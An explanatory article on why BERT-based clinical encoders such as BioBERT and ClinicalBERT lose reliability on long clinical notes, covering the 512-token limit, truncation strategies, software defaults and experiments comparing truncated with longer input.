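# Why BioBERT and ClinicalBERT lose reliability on long, noisy clinical notes

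## The models, the notes and the 512-token limit

BioBERT and ClinicalBERT are language models for medical text. Both are based on BERT, a general-purpose model that Google researchers released in 2018. Researchers use them to classify clinical notes, extract diagnoses and drugs, and predict outcomes such as death or hospital readmission. All three models are encoders, which turn a whole text into lists of numbers that a small added classifier uses to produce an answer. Each can take in at most 512 tokens at once, where a token is a word or part of a word.

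Many hospital notes run to thousands of tokens. Clinicians write them quickly, with abbreviations, misspellings and pasted passages, and writing habits differ between hospitals. A prediction can therefore go wrong because the relevant passage lies beyond the 512th token, or because it is written in a form that was rare in the model's training text.

Most research has since focused on generative models, which write text. In *BioClinical ModernBERT*, Sounack, Davis and colleagues (2025) argue that encoders are still better suited to classification and extraction, partly because they need little compute to run.

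### From words to predictions

BERT has a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, and software uses a method called WordPiece to break any word outside it into pieces that the vocabulary does contain. *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (Gu, Tinn and colleagues, 2020) describes how WordPiece builds the vocabulary. The algorithm starts from single characters and repeatedly joins two existing pieces into a new one, choosing the join that best fits a simple statistical model of the text, until the vocabulary reaches its set size.

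BERT's vocabulary came from books and Wikipedia, so everyday words have their own tokens, but many medical words are split into several. "Hypertension" becomes "hyper" and "tension", and "naloxone" becomes "na", "lo", "xon" and "e". Longer terms can split into even more tokens, such as "Immunoglobulin", which Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2019) show splitting into seven in *BioBERT*. Medical text can therefore take more tokens than it has words.

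BERT adds a special token, CLS (for "classification"), to the start of every input and a separator token to the end. The example line therefore fills 11 of the 512 places, and a long note has 510 places for its text.

Each token enters the encoder as a list of 768 numbers, which is the sum of one list for the token itself, one for its position and one for the segment of text it belongs to. The standard model has position lists for only 512 places, so its input window is 512 tokens. Twelve layers then revise the numbers. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention computes, for every token, a set of weights over all the tokens in the input, and the token's new numbers are a weighted mixture drawn from all of them. By the last layer, the numbers for "given" depend on "patient" to the left and "naloxone" to the right, but not on any text outside the window.

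Training has two stages. In pretraining, as Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) describe in *BERT*, the software picks 15% of the tokens at random. It replaces 80% of these with a blank and 10% with a random token, and leaves 10% unchanged. The model learns to restore the original tokens from the words on both sides. It also learns to tell whether one passage followed another in the source text. Neither task needs human labels, so the training text can run to billions of words.

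Fine-tuning comes next and does need labels, for example a few thousand past hospital stays with a record of who came back. For classification, the added layer uses only the final numbers at the CLS token. Huang, Altosaar and Ranganath (2020), in *ClinicalBERT*, write the step for readmission as

P(readmission) = σ(W · h)

where h is the list of 768 numbers at the CLS token, W is a set of learned weights, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning adjusts W and the parameters of the encoder together. Devlin and colleagues warn that the CLS numbers are not a meaningful summary of a text before this stage. For extraction, the added layer sits on every token instead, and marks "hypertension" as a medical problem and "naloxone" as a treatment.

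### The family of models

The medical versions of BERT differ mainly in their pretraining text. Lee and colleagues built BioBERT by continuing to pretrain Google's BERT on research papers. They kept BERT's vocabulary so that the two models would remain interchangeable, reasoning that pieces of words could still represent any new term. Version 1.1 used only PubMed abstracts, without the full articles used in the first release.

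Two separate models share the name ClinicalBERT. Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues (2019), in *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings*, continued pretraining both BERT and BioBERT on hospital notes, once with notes of every type and once with discharge summaries alone. The version that starts from BioBERT and covers all note types circulates as Bio_ClinicalBERT. Huang and colleagues built theirs at the same time, directly from BERT, to predict readmission. Gu and colleagues and Sounack and colleagues both use the bare name only for Alsentzer's model, which is sensible as long as Huang's is always identified by its author. The models also differ in the length of their pretraining passages, which is relevant to long notes. Alsentzer and colleagues used passages of at most 128 tokens, while Huang and colleagues pretrained first at 128 tokens and then for an equally long round at 512.

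Peng, Yan and Lu (2019), in *Transfer Learning in Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, trained the model now known as BlueBERT on both papers and notes. Gu and colleagues trained PubMedBERT from scratch on PubMed abstracts, without reusing the general-purpose model or its vocabulary. Both "hypertension" and "naloxone" are single tokens in PubMedBERT, so the example line shrinks from nine tokens to five. However, its pretraining text contains no clinical notes.

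| Model | Starting point | Text used in pretraining | Vocabulary | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | none | Wikipedia, 2.5 billion words; books, 0.8 billion | its own, from general text | Devlin and colleagues |
| BioBERT | BERT | PubMed abstracts, 4.5 billion words; in the first release also full articles, 13.5 billion | BERT's | Lee and colleagues |
| ClinicalBERT (Alsentzer) | BioBERT | about 2 million MIMIC-III notes | BERT's | Alsentzer and colleagues |
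| ClinicalBERT (Huang) | BERT | MIMIC-III notes; discharge summaries only for the readmission tests | BERT's | Huang and colleagues |
| BlueBERT | BERT | PubMed abstracts, over 4 billion words; MIMIC-III notes, over 0.5 billion | BERT's | Peng and colleagues |
| PubMedBERT | none | 14 million PubMed abstracts, 3.2 billion words | its own, from PubMed | Gu and colleagues |

Newer encoders have longer windows. BioClinical ModernBERT, from Sounack and colleagues, takes 8,192 tokens. Its clinical pretraining text comes from 20 collections in several countries, but over 95% of it comes from one source, the MIMIC collections, which every clinical model in the table also depends on.

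### What clinical notes look like

MIMIC-III contains the records of patients treated in intensive care at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012. Its 2,083,180 notes are of many kinds. In *Comparing representations of long clinical texts for the task of patient note-identification*, Alsaidi, Vincent and colleagues (2025) count over a million nursing notes, 522,279 radiology reports, 141,624 physician notes and 59,652 discharge summaries. A discharge summary covers a whole stay, including findings, treatment and the patient's condition on leaving. Researchers often use discharge summaries for prediction, although they make up under 3% of the notes.

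Clinical notes leave out words. "Given naloxone", for example, has neither a subject nor a full verb, and a doctor would probably shorten "patient" and "hypertension" too. Drug orders contain many abbreviations such as "p.o." (by mouth) and "q.d." (once a day), and software that splits text into sentences can mistake their full stops for sentence endings. Huang and colleagues dealt with this by joining any fragment under 20 words to the previous sentence. Notes also mix free text with section headings, laboratory values and medication lists.

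To protect patients, the curators of MIMIC-III replaced names, dates and places in the published notes with placeholders, such as an impossible date in 2126 enclosed in brackets and asterisks. According to *Hurtful Words* (2020), the developers of earlier clinical BERT models either left these placeholders in the training text or deleted them. Notes in a working hospital contain real names and dates instead.

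Most physician notes exceed the 512-token limit. Alsaidi and colleagues examined 33,660 in MIMIC-III and found that 28,266 (84%) were too long. The median was 1,823 tokens, about three and a half times the limit. French-language notes on kidney patients at the Necker hospital in Paris were shorter, with a median of 897 tokens. Sounack and colleagues used 2,270 MIMIC-III notes, labelled for the presence of 14 medical conditions, that averaged more than 3,100 tokens.

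Outpatient notes are shorter but have grown. Rule, Bedrick and colleagues (2021), in *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*, measured 2.7 million of them at Oregon Health & Science University and found that the median rose from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018. Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024), in *Call me Dr Ishmael*, found that the notes on file for a typical emergency patient in 2022 came to 58,662 words or 98,308 tokens, about 1.7 tokens per word. They used the tokenizer of the GPT models, so the rate is only a rough guide to WordPiece. At that rate, 512 tokens hold about 300 words. In 2018 three quarters of the Oregon notes had 399 words or more, so most of them would have exceeded the limit.

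Patterson and colleagues found that the median emergency patient had 359 earlier notes on file in 2022, compared with 5 in 2006, when the hospital system had just introduced electronic records. To use that history, a model would have to process a text nearly 200 times the size of its window.

Much of this text is reused. Rule and colleagues compared each outpatient note with the same author's previous note on the same patient and counted the words that recurred in the same order. The median share of these words rose from 47.9% to 58.8% over the decade. In 2018 clinicians typed only 29% of the text, while 56% came from templates and 15% was copied. *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings* put redundant text at 68% in inpatient notes and 61% in outpatient notes.

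Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, analysed 60,127 progress notes written between 2017 and 2022 in an intensive care unit at one academic centre. Notes by residents (doctors in training) grew by 21%, and the copied share of their text rose from 42% to 56%. One reviewer checked the copied passages in 173 of these notes against orders, laboratory results and scans, and found at least one error in 86% of them. Most of the errors were omissions, such as an antibiotic that the patient was receiving but the plan did not mention. About a tenth were statements that were no longer true. A model that reads such a note accurately will repeat its errors, even with a longer input window.

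Not all notes have grown much. Senior doctors' notes in the same unit lengthened by only 2%. The review *Impact of Patient Online Record Access on Documentation* cites two studies in which notes became longer once patients could read their records, and one in which they shortened over the long term. MIMIC-III stops in 2012, before much of the growth that Rule and colleagues measured, so present-day notes may well exceed the 512-token limit by more than MIMIC-III notes do.

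### Tasks and scores

Four tasks recur in the research. ICD coding assigns standard diagnosis and procedure codes to a hospital stay based on its notes. Readmission prediction estimates the chance that a patient will return to the hospital, usually within 30 days, and mortality prediction estimates the chance that the patient will die. Concept extraction marks each mention of a medical problem, test or treatment.

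The 512-token limit matters far less for extraction, because a model can process a note one sentence at a time. Most of the tests that first established these models' reputations used similarly short inputs. Alsentzer and colleagues capped the input at 150 tokens in all their tasks. In the ten data sets that Peng and colleagues assembled, the average sentence length ranges from 11 to 42 words, and for the one whole-document task they had the model label each sentence separately and then combined the labels. A high score on such tests doesn't show how a model handles a 2,000-token note.

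Simple accuracy is a poor measure for the prediction tasks, because the outcomes are rare. In the data that Huang and colleagues used, 2,963 of 45,321 stays led to a readmission, so a model that never predicted one would be right 93% of the time. Researchers rely on other scores, which a small example can explain. Suppose a model gives eight patients these probabilities of readmission:

| Patients | Predicted probabilities |
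|---|---|
| Three who did return | 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 |
| Five who did not | 0.7, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 |

If the hospital flags everyone who scores 0.5 or above, it flags four patients, two of them correctly. **Precision**, the share of flagged patients who did return, is 2/4, or 50%. **Recall**, the share of returning patients whom the model flagged, is 2/3, or 67%. **F1** is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.50 × 0.67 / (0.50 + 0.67), or 57%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure, so a model cannot get a high F1 by flagging everybody. ICD coding involves many codes, and papers report F1 in two forms. Micro F1 pools the decisions on all codes, so common codes dominate. Macro F1 averages the separate scores for each code, so rare codes count as much as common ones. In concept extraction, a strict F1 counts a phrase as correct only if both its label and its exact boundaries match.

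**AUC** is the probability that the model ranks a random patient who returned above a random patient who did not, so it does not depend on a cut-off. The example has 3 × 5 = 15 such pairs. The patients at 0.9 and 0.8 rank above all five who did not return, and the patient at 0.4 ranks above three of them, so the model orders 13 pairs correctly. The AUC is 13/15, or 87%, compared with 50% for random ranking. If the model halved every probability, the AUC would not change, but the hospital would flag nobody at the same cut-off. AUC does not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

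A model with a respectable AUC can still miss most cases. ClinicalBERT (Huang) reached an AUC of 71.4% when predicting readmission from discharge summaries, against 69.2% for plain BERT. To spare clinicians false alarms, Huang and colleagues then set the cut-off so that 80% of flagged patients were readmitted. At that setting the model caught 24% of the readmissions, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points across five splits of the data.

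## What truncation removes from a note

When a note exceeds 512 tokens, software usually truncates it, discarding the text that does not fit, and the encoder processes the rest. BERT's design and the layout of hospital notes determine how much text is lost and which parts, so most of the loss is predictable without an experiment.

### Why the window stops at 512

Self-attention alone ignores word order, so BERT adds a vector for each token's position. It learned 512 of these vectors in pretraining, and no formula can produce one for position 513. A longer window would therefore need new vectors and further training. Hugging Face, whose software library many researchers use to run BERT models, describes the setting for this limit as "the maximum sequence length that this model might ever be used with". The default is 512.

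The 512-token limit likely exists to keep computation manageable. Self-attention computes a weight for every pair of tokens, so the work grows with the square of the input's length. Each time the mechanism runs, an input of 512 tokens requires 262,144 weights, while one of 2,576 tokens, about the length of a long discharge summary, requires 6.6 million, or about 25 times as many.

Even 512-token passages took a lot of computation in 2018. Devlin and colleagues ran 90% of BERT's pretraining steps on 128-token passages, which need a sixteenth as many attention weights, and used 512-token passages only for the last 10%, so that the model could learn the later positions. Positions 129 to 512 therefore had far less training than the first 128. The imbalance is greater in ClinicalBERT, because its clinical pretraining passages stopped at 128 tokens and the last 384 positions received no training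 on clinical text until fine-tuning.

### How much of a note is left

If splitting words into pieces adds 25% to the count, a 2,061-word discharge summary has about 2,576 tokens. The 510 tokens that fit are 20% of the note, or roughly its first 400 words. The 25% is optimistic for clinical text. At the 1.7 tokens per word that Patterson's group measured with a different tokenizer, the same note would have about 3,500 tokens, and under 15% of them would fit.

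Published estimates of the surviving share are somewhat higher, at about 25%. The method of averaging can explain the gap. For example, if one note has 1,000 tokens and another has 4,000, the first keeps 51% of its text and the second 13%, for an average of 32% per note. But only 1,020 of the 5,000 tokens survive, which is 20%. Short notes raise the per-note average, and any note under the limit counts as 100%. The longest notes lose the largest share of their text, and they probably describe the longest and most complicated stays.

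Where the cut falls also depends on the model. PubMedBERT keeps more medical words whole than BioBERT and ClinicalBERT do, so it fits more of the same note into its 510 tokens. Misspellings and unusual abbreviations tend to split into several tokens, and each extra token pushes another off the end.

### Which sections survive

Discharge summaries in the MIMIC collections follow a fairly stable order. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026) identified 24 sections that keep the same relative order across 300,720 MIMIC-IV summaries, after removing reports with disordered or badly incomplete sections. A summary opens with administrative fields, the presenting complaint and any major procedure, followed by the history of the present illness, earlier medical history, the physical examination and test results. The MIMIC-III template reproduced in *Neural Summarization of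 Electronic Health Records* (Pal, Bahrainian and colleagues, 2023) follows much the same order. The account of the hospital stay usually sits in the middle, according to *discharge me*, Stanford AIMI's web page for a contest in generating discharge summary text. Medication lists, the discharge diagnosis and instructions to the patient come after it.

Software can keep the first 510 tokens (head-only), the last 510 (tail-only), or some from each end. Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2019) compared these options in *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* and chose, for the mixed version, 128 tokens from the start and 382 from the end. The table applies all three to a 2,576-token summary. The sections are in their usual order, but their lengths are invented for illustration.

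| Section | Token positions | First 510 | Last 510 | First 128 and last 382 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, service, allergies and other fields | 1–60 | all | none | all |
| Presenting complaint, major procedure | 61–90 | all | none | all |
| History of present illness | 91–420 | all | none | first 38 tokens |
| Past medical, social and family history | 421–600 | half | none | none |
| Physical examination | 601–850 | none | none | none |
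| Test results | 851–1,450 | none | none | none |
| Hospital course | 1,451–2,000 | none | none | none |
| Medications on admission and at discharge | 2,001–2,330 | none | 80% | 41% |
| Disposition, diagnosis, condition at discharge | 2,331–2,410 | none | all | all |
| Instructions and follow-up | 2,411–2,576 | none | all | all |

All three options lose the test results and the hospital course, which record what the doctors found and what happened to the patient. What is lost would change with the section lengths. For example, if a patient takes only two drugs, the medication list is short and the last 510 tokens might reach back into the hospital course. The test results section varies especially widely in length, and Schwethelm and colleagues found that it ranges from a single line to several pages of laboratory and imaging reports. In MIMIC-IV, some token positions at the front are also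 wasted, because the curators blanked out eight of the 24 sections entirely, including name, admission date and date of birth.

The evidence for the mixed option comes from film reviews and Chinese news articles. On the reviews, Sun and colleagues measured error rates of 5.63% for head-only, 5.44% for tail-only and 5.42% for the mixture. On the news articles, the rates were 2.58% for head-only, 3.17% for tail-only and 2.43% for the mixture. These differences are small, and only 13% of the reviews exceeded 512 tokens, so all three options gave the model the same input for most reviews. Sun and colleagues reasoned that the key information in an article usually lies at the beginning and end, but much of the clinical narrative in a discharge summary is in the middle.

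A system can also choose passages by content. *A Survey on Long Text Modeling with Transformers* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2023) describes systems in which one component picks out the relevant passages and a second processes only those. A simple version is feasible for discharge summaries because their headings are stable, so a program could look for the hospital course and put it first. However, only 89% of the summaries in the data of Schwethelm and colleagues have a hospital course, and 80% have test results. The removal of identifying details had also damaged some of the headings. A heading reduced to "Discharge" and a blank could introduce either the patient's condition or their destination.

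### Identical predictions for different patients

Under head-only truncation, the model's output depends only on the first 510 tokens of a note. Two notes that share those tokens get the same predicted probability, whatever comes after. For example, suppose two summaries have the same first 510 tokens, about a 70-year-old admitted with pneumonia. The model predicts the same readmission risk for both, even if one goes on to describe four uneventful days and a discharge home, and the other a cardiac arrest and three weeks in intensive care.

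Two versions of one patient's note could often share their first 510 tokens, though notes from different patients rarely will. If a doctor adds a new scan result or corrects the discharge diagnosis after that point, the prediction stays the same. The same is true when a doctor copies the previous day's progress note and adds to it at the bottom. A system that rescores the patient after each update would then show a steady risk, which a clinician could easily mistake for a sign that the patient was stable.

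Changes above the cut can alter a prediction even when no fact about the patient has changed. If a hospital adds a 100-token template to the top of every note, it pushes 100 tokens of clinical text out of the window. Because layout affects what the model reads, two hospitals that record the same facts in a different order can get different predictions for the same patient.

### What fine-tuning learns from an opening

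Truncation also changes what the model learns. Fine-tuning adjusts the parameters to maximise the log-probability of the correct label, and on truncated notes that probability can depend only on the opening. Given enough data and a flexible enough model, the best result is therefore

P(label | opening) = Σ P(rest | opening) × P(label | opening, rest)

where the sum runs over every way in which a note with that opening might continue. The prediction is an average over all those continuations.

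Suppose 100 past patients had notes with near-identical openings. Eighty had uneventful stays, and 5% of them returned to the hospital. The other twenty had complicated stays, and 40% of them returned. The model learns to predict 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12% for everyone. This is the correct rate for the group, so the prediction could be well calibrated, but it is more than double the risk of the first set of patients and less than a third of the risk of the second. The model also cannot rank patients within the group by risk.

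Because the model has to distinguish patients by the openings of their notes, fine-tuning teaches it to rely on whatever clues appear there, such as age, sex, hospital service and presenting complaint. The problem is clearest in ICD coding. Suppose a patient comes in with a broken hip and develops kidney failure on the fourth day. The stay is coded for kidney failure, but truncation removes the only passage that mentions it. Training then pairs the code with a description of a broken hip, and the model can reduce its error only by linking kidney failure to features such as old age or orthopaedic surgery. These links may hold for groups of patients at the training hospital but may not at a hospital with a different mix of patients.

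Keeping the end of the note can leak the outcome a model is meant to predict. The closing sections include the discharge diagnosis, which is useful for coding, but also the disposition, which records where the patient went. In a summary written after a death, the disposition shows that the patient died. A model that relied on it to predict mortality would score well in a retrospective test but be useless during the stay, before anyone has written that field.

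### Silent truncation in software

The standard software makes it easy to overlook what truncation removes. Hugging Face's current *Tokenizer* documentation, which covers the component that splits text into tokens, lists truncation as off by default. If a user passes in a long note with this setting, the software warns that the text exceeds the model's maximum and that running it "will result in indexing errors". The encoder then fails because it has no position list for token 513.

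The usual way to stop the error message is to set `truncation=True`, which cuts longer notes to the model's maximum length. The software normally removes text from the end, although the `truncation_side` setting can make it cut from the beginning. The documentation describes no warning for the lost text. The software can return and count the discarded tokens, but only if the user also turns on `return_overflowing_tokens`, which is off by default.

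The classifier returns one probability, in the same format for a complete note as for a fifth of one, so its output does not show that a note was truncated. A developer who inspects the inputs might notice that many are exactly 512 tokens long, but a clinician who sees only the risk score would have no such hint.

The setting also cuts nothing if the tokenizer has no stored maximum, because the limit then defaults to 10^30 tokens and the user has to specify 512 by hand. Other programs built on these models add their own defaults. For example, gobbli, a wrapper for Google's original BERT code, truncates at 128 tokens unless the user changes the setting. At that limit, about 5% of the example summary would remain.

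Published advice on truncation suits shorter texts. Hugging Face's *Padding and truncation* recommends cutting texts to the model's maximum length, which it says "works pretty well" in most cases. In *Token indices sequence length is too long*, a thread on the support forum for the annotation tool Prodigy, a user training a model asked about the length warning. The reply explained that the software was shortening the texts internally and that the user could probably ignore the warning if it appeared rarely. That is reasonable advice for product reviews or news items, but the warning would apply to 84% of the MIMIC-III physician notes that Alsaidi's group measured.

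### When the lost text matters

Truncation may not make predictions worse on a particular task. In terms of the formula above, it does no harm when P(label | opening, rest) equals P(label | opening), that is, when the rest of the note adds no information about the label beyond what the opening provides. This may be nearly true for some tasks, because the history of the present illness often names the main problem and much of a hospital note repeats earlier text. Dong and colleagues report that a model fine-tuned on truncated text can outperform more elaborate systems when the key facts come early, but that performance can drop sharply when they are spread through the document.

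More text does not guarantee a better model. An ideal predictor could never do worse with the whole note than with its opening, because it could ignore the rest. A real model fine-tuned on a few thousand stays might do worse, since a longer input also contains more accidental patterns for it to fit. Measuring the loss from truncation therefore requires experiments that vary the input while keeping the task fixed. Extraction is an exception, because a model given the truncated note cannot list a drug that appears only after the cut. Its output then looks the same as it would for a patient who never took the drug.

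## Experiments that compare truncated notes with longer input

To measure how truncation affects performance, researchers train a model on the opening of each note, train it again on more of the text, and compare the scores. Most of these experiments assign ICD codes to MIMIC-III discharge summaries. In *Towards BERT-based Automatic ICD Coding*, Pascual, Luck and Wattenhofer (2021) report a median of 2,500 tokens per summary, a maximum of 18,429 and an average of 13 codes. The collection contains 8,921 different codes, most of them rare, so many researchers keep only the 50 most frequent.

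### Longer input in ICD coding

Ji, Hölttä and Marttinen (2021), in *Does the Magic of BERT Apply to Medical Code Assignment?*, compared truncated and longer input on the 50-code task, with 8,066 summaries for training and 1,729 for testing. The truncated version gave the encoder the first 512 tokens, and one added layer turned the encoder's output for the CLS token into a probability for each code. The longer version kept up to 2,500 tokens and split them into pieces that fit the window. A small additional transformer (more self-attention layers) combined the results and passed them to the same kind of classifier. The table gives micro F1 for five of their seven models.

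| Model | First 512 tokens | Up to 2,500 tokens | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 51.6 | 59.4 | 7.8 |
| BioBERT | 55.4 | 65.6 | 10.2 |
| ClinicalBERT | 56.9 | 62.5 | 5.6 |
| PubMedBERT | 57.3 | 64.2 | 6.9 |
| BlueBERT | 36.6 | 65.1 | 28.5 |

All seven models improved, but BlueBERT's gain is probably misleading. On truncated notes, its micro AUC was 82.1, only about three points below the best of the other models, while its F1 was far lower than theirs. The truncated BlueBERT therefore ranked the codes almost as well as the other models but probably gave too many correct codes a probability below the cut-off used to compute F1. That is a problem with one training run more than with input length.

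Some of the gain could also come from model size, because the model that reads the longer input has an extra transformer and about 115 million parameters, compared with 109 million for the truncated one. Classifier design affects the results too. When Ji and colleagues kept the input at 2,500 tokens and switched to a classifier with separate attention weights for each code, micro F1 fell by 5.2 points for BERT and rose by 3.9 for PubMedBERT. These changes are close in size to ClinicalBERT's whole gain from longer input.

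However, Pascual and colleagues found that extra layers helped little when the text stayed the same. They combined PubMedBERT's output from the beginning and end of each summary in nine ways, with between 1 million and 18 million parameters, and micro AUC varied by at most 0.57 points. In Ji and colleagues' experiment, longer input raised micro AUC by at least 5.2 points for every model. The additional transformer therefore probably accounts for only a small part of the improvement.

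Two later experiments avoid the confound. In *BERT for Long Documents*, Afkanpour, Adeel and colleagues (2022) used the same two-layer BERT, with the same number of parameters, at every input length. They trained it on the first 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens of each summary, splitting longer inputs into 512-token pieces. On all 8,921 codes, micro F1 rose from 41.5 at 512 tokens to 56.8 at 8,192. Scores also rose with length on the 50-code task and on MIMIC-IV. Their encoder was much smaller than ClinicalBERT and had no medical pretraining, so the size of the gain may differ for ClinicalBERT.

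The cleanest test is in *Revisiting Transformer-based Models for Long Document Classification* by Dai, Darkner and colleagues (2022). They varied only the maximum input length of Longformer, a general-purpose encoder that takes up to 4,096 tokens. The scores below are averages over five training runs on the 50-code task, measured on the development set, which researchers use to choose between model versions.

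| Maximum input | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 52.2 | 39.2 |
| 1,024 tokens | 56.3 | 43.2 |
| 2,048 tokens | 60.5 | 48.2 |
| 4,096 tokens | 64.0 | 53.1 |

Micro F1 rose by 11.8 points in total, and the standard deviation across runs was at most 0.5. Summaries have about six of the 50 codes on average. If precision and recall are equal, a model with a micro F1 of 52 predicts about six codes per summary and gets about three right, while at 64 it gets nearly four right. The first 512 extra tokens added about as much as the next 1,024, so text near the beginning improved the score more per token than later text.

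Longer input also raised Longformer's micro F1 by well over twice as much as pretraining on clinical text did. When Dai and colleagues continued Longformer's pretraining on the MIMIC-III notes, its micro F1 at 4,096 tokens rose by another 4.5 points. The same step added 2.8 points to RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, at 512 tokens.

The extra text seems to help because it contains more of the relevant phrases. Longformer saves computation by letting most tokens attend only to their neighbours. Dai and colleagues shrank that neighbourhood from 512 tokens to 32, and micro F1 fell only from 68.5 to 67.9. A phrase such as "acute renal failure" is often enough to justify a code, so the input has to include that phrase, but the model seldom has to connect it to a passage a thousand tokens away. Afkanpour and colleagues also conjecture that short snippets are often enough, and their model did well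 although no token could attend beyond its own 512-token piece.

The benefit levels off once the input covers most notes. Dai and colleagues tested a model that split notes into pieces and measured a test micro F1 of 69.5 at 4,096 tokens and 70.1 at 8,192. Li and Yu (2019), in *ICD Coding from Clinical Text Using Multi-Filter Residual Convolutional Neural Network*, tested a convolutional model, which detects short patterns of words and has no 512-token limit. They raised its maximum input from 2,500 to 6,500 tokens in four steps and found no significant difference, as micro F1 stayed between 55.7 and 56.6.

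Newer comparisons of encoders often change several things at once. For example, Sounack and colleagues compare BioClinical ModernBERT with ClinicalBERT, which differs in design and pretraining text as well as window length, so a difference in scores cannot be attributed to window length. Even two long-window encoders can differ in the length of their pretraining inputs. BioClinical ModernBERT was pretrained on 8,192-token inputs, while another model, Clinical ModernBERT, was pretrained on 128-token passages.

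### Which part of a note to keep

A developer limited to 512 tokens can still choose which ones the model reads. Pascual and colleagues trained PubMedBERT on the first 512 tokens of each discharge summary, on the last 512, or on 256 from each end. The opening gave the best AUC on the 50-code task. The mixture was slightly worse, and the end was more than three points worse with a non-linear classifier. Sun's group had found a mixture of beginning and end best for film reviews and news, but that finding did not transfer to this task.

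The weak result for the end of the note is somewhat surprising, because the closing sections contain the discharge diagnosis. One likely reason is that medication lists and patient instructions take up much of that space. The opening usually covers the patient's existing illnesses, and the most frequent codes include chronic conditions such as hypertension.

Pascual and colleagues combined the outputs for the first 512 and last 512 tokens, which raised macro AUC by a little over one point compared with the first 512 alone. This gain was much smaller than the one Ji's group got from a 2,500-token input. The two groups trained their models differently, but the comparison suggests that much of the missing evidence is in the middle of the summary, which includes the test results and hospital course.

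Pascual and colleagues fine-tuned PubMedBERT on every 512-token chunk of each summary separately, labeling each chunk with the codes for the whole stay, but the validation error did not fall. A chunk of discharge instructions might have been labeled with pneumonia without mentioning it, so the model had little to learn from.

Dai and colleagues compared three ways of choosing 512 tokens for RoBERTa: the first 512, a random 512, and the 512 with the highest TF-IDF scores, a measure that favours words that are frequent in one document and rare in others. Micro F1 on the test set was 56.1 for the first tokens, 51.1 for the random tokens and 55.2 for the TF-IDF tokens. The random tokens scored only five points lower than the first tokens, which suggests that information about the codes is spread through the whole note. All three selections were at least 12 points behind the best Longformer, which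 scored 68.2.

Selection has worked better in readmission prediction. *Characterizing the Value of Information in Medical Notes* (Hsu, Karnwal and colleagues, 2020) used all the notes from each hospital stay in MIMIC-III, which averaged 11,135 tokens per stay. It scored models by PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing would score about 7%, the share of positive cases in the data.

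Hsu and colleagues' main model was logistic regression, which gives each word a weight and adds the weights up. Its PR-AUC was 15.5% when trained on all the notes and 21.9% when trained on the discharge summary alone, so leaving out most of the text improved the prediction. They then kept only a fifth of each discharge summary, choosing sentences by simple rules such as the share of medical terms or the similarity to earlier notes. The sentences least similar to earlier notes gave 19.4%, better than all the notes but worse than the complete summary.

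They also tested ClinicalBERT, giving it 400 selected tokens per stay because of its input limit. It did about as well on the selected text as logistic regression, which only weighs individual words. The best similarity rule took half its sentences from those most like earlier notes and half from those least like them. None of the selection rules simply kept the opening, so the experiment does not show whether selected sentences would beat ordinary truncation.

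Hsu and colleagues divided the discharge summaries into four groups by length. They found that selecting sentences helped most in the longest group, and that in the shortest group it was hard to pick sentences that did better than the full text.

A more recent experiment does compare selected passages with the opening of the text, but it uses Reddit posts instead of clinical notes. Hammad and Rababah (2026), in *Domain-informed density extraction for robust mental health classification*, classified posts of at least 500 words by the mental-health forum they came from. They listed 354 words that distinguished the forums, leaving out the names of disorders, and extracted the passages where these words were most concentrated. The classifier was MentalBERT, a BERT model for mental-health text with the same 512-token limit.

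On 5,538 test posts, macro F1 was 76.7 with the opening of each post and 79.0 with the selected passages, a difference of 2.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 4.1). Selection had limited room to help because most posts were only slightly longer than the window and, as Hammad and Rababah note, people tend to state their problem at the beginning. A hospital note several times longer than the window leaves more room for improvement, but a word list would also have to handle the note's abbreviations.

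Their study also shows how experiments with chunks can produce false gains. If researchers split posts into chunks and duplicate examples from rare classes before separating training from test data, pieces of the same post can end up in both. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, reached a macro F1 of 96.0 with that order of steps, but only 67.0 when Hammad and Rababah separated the posts first. The same error in a study of clinical notes would make longer input look much better than it is.

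### Where truncation costs little

Longer input looks less useful on general benchmarks. Park, Vyas and Shah (2022), in *Efficient Classification of Long Documents Using Transformers*, compared truncated BERT with three systems designed for long documents, using six data sets of news articles, newsgroup posts, European Union laws and book summaries. Truncated BERT matched or beat most of the specialised systems on several data sets. It was clearly the worst only on a set where each document was two book summaries joined together. The specialised systems also needed more computation, and Longformer took about 12 times as long as BERT to train and run.

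Park and colleagues also tested the role of position by reversing the order of sections in EU laws, which moved the two most useful sections for classification from the beginning to the end. BERT's micro F1 fell only from 73.1 to 70.5. About half of the laws fit completely in its input window, which probably explains much of why the loss was small.

The documents in these benchmarks are much shorter than hospital discharge summaries. Average lengths ranged from 369 tokens for newsgroup posts to 1,149 for the paired book summaries, compared with about 2,700 for MIMIC-III discharge summaries. The results are therefore good evidence about moderately long text, but they provide little evidence about notes five times the size of the model's input window.

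Truncation rarely affects some clinical collections because their documents are short. Torri, Barbieri and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic identification of diagnosis from hospital discharge letters*, used 33,176 Italian letters about children who had visited emergency rooms or stayed in hospital. After the researchers removed headers and footers, about 90% of the letters had fewer than 512 tokens. The median letter had 4,515 characters, probably more than 512 tokens, so the cleaning seems to have removed a lot of text. Removing administrative text may be the easiest way to reduce truncation, as long as the deleted parts contain nothing clinical.

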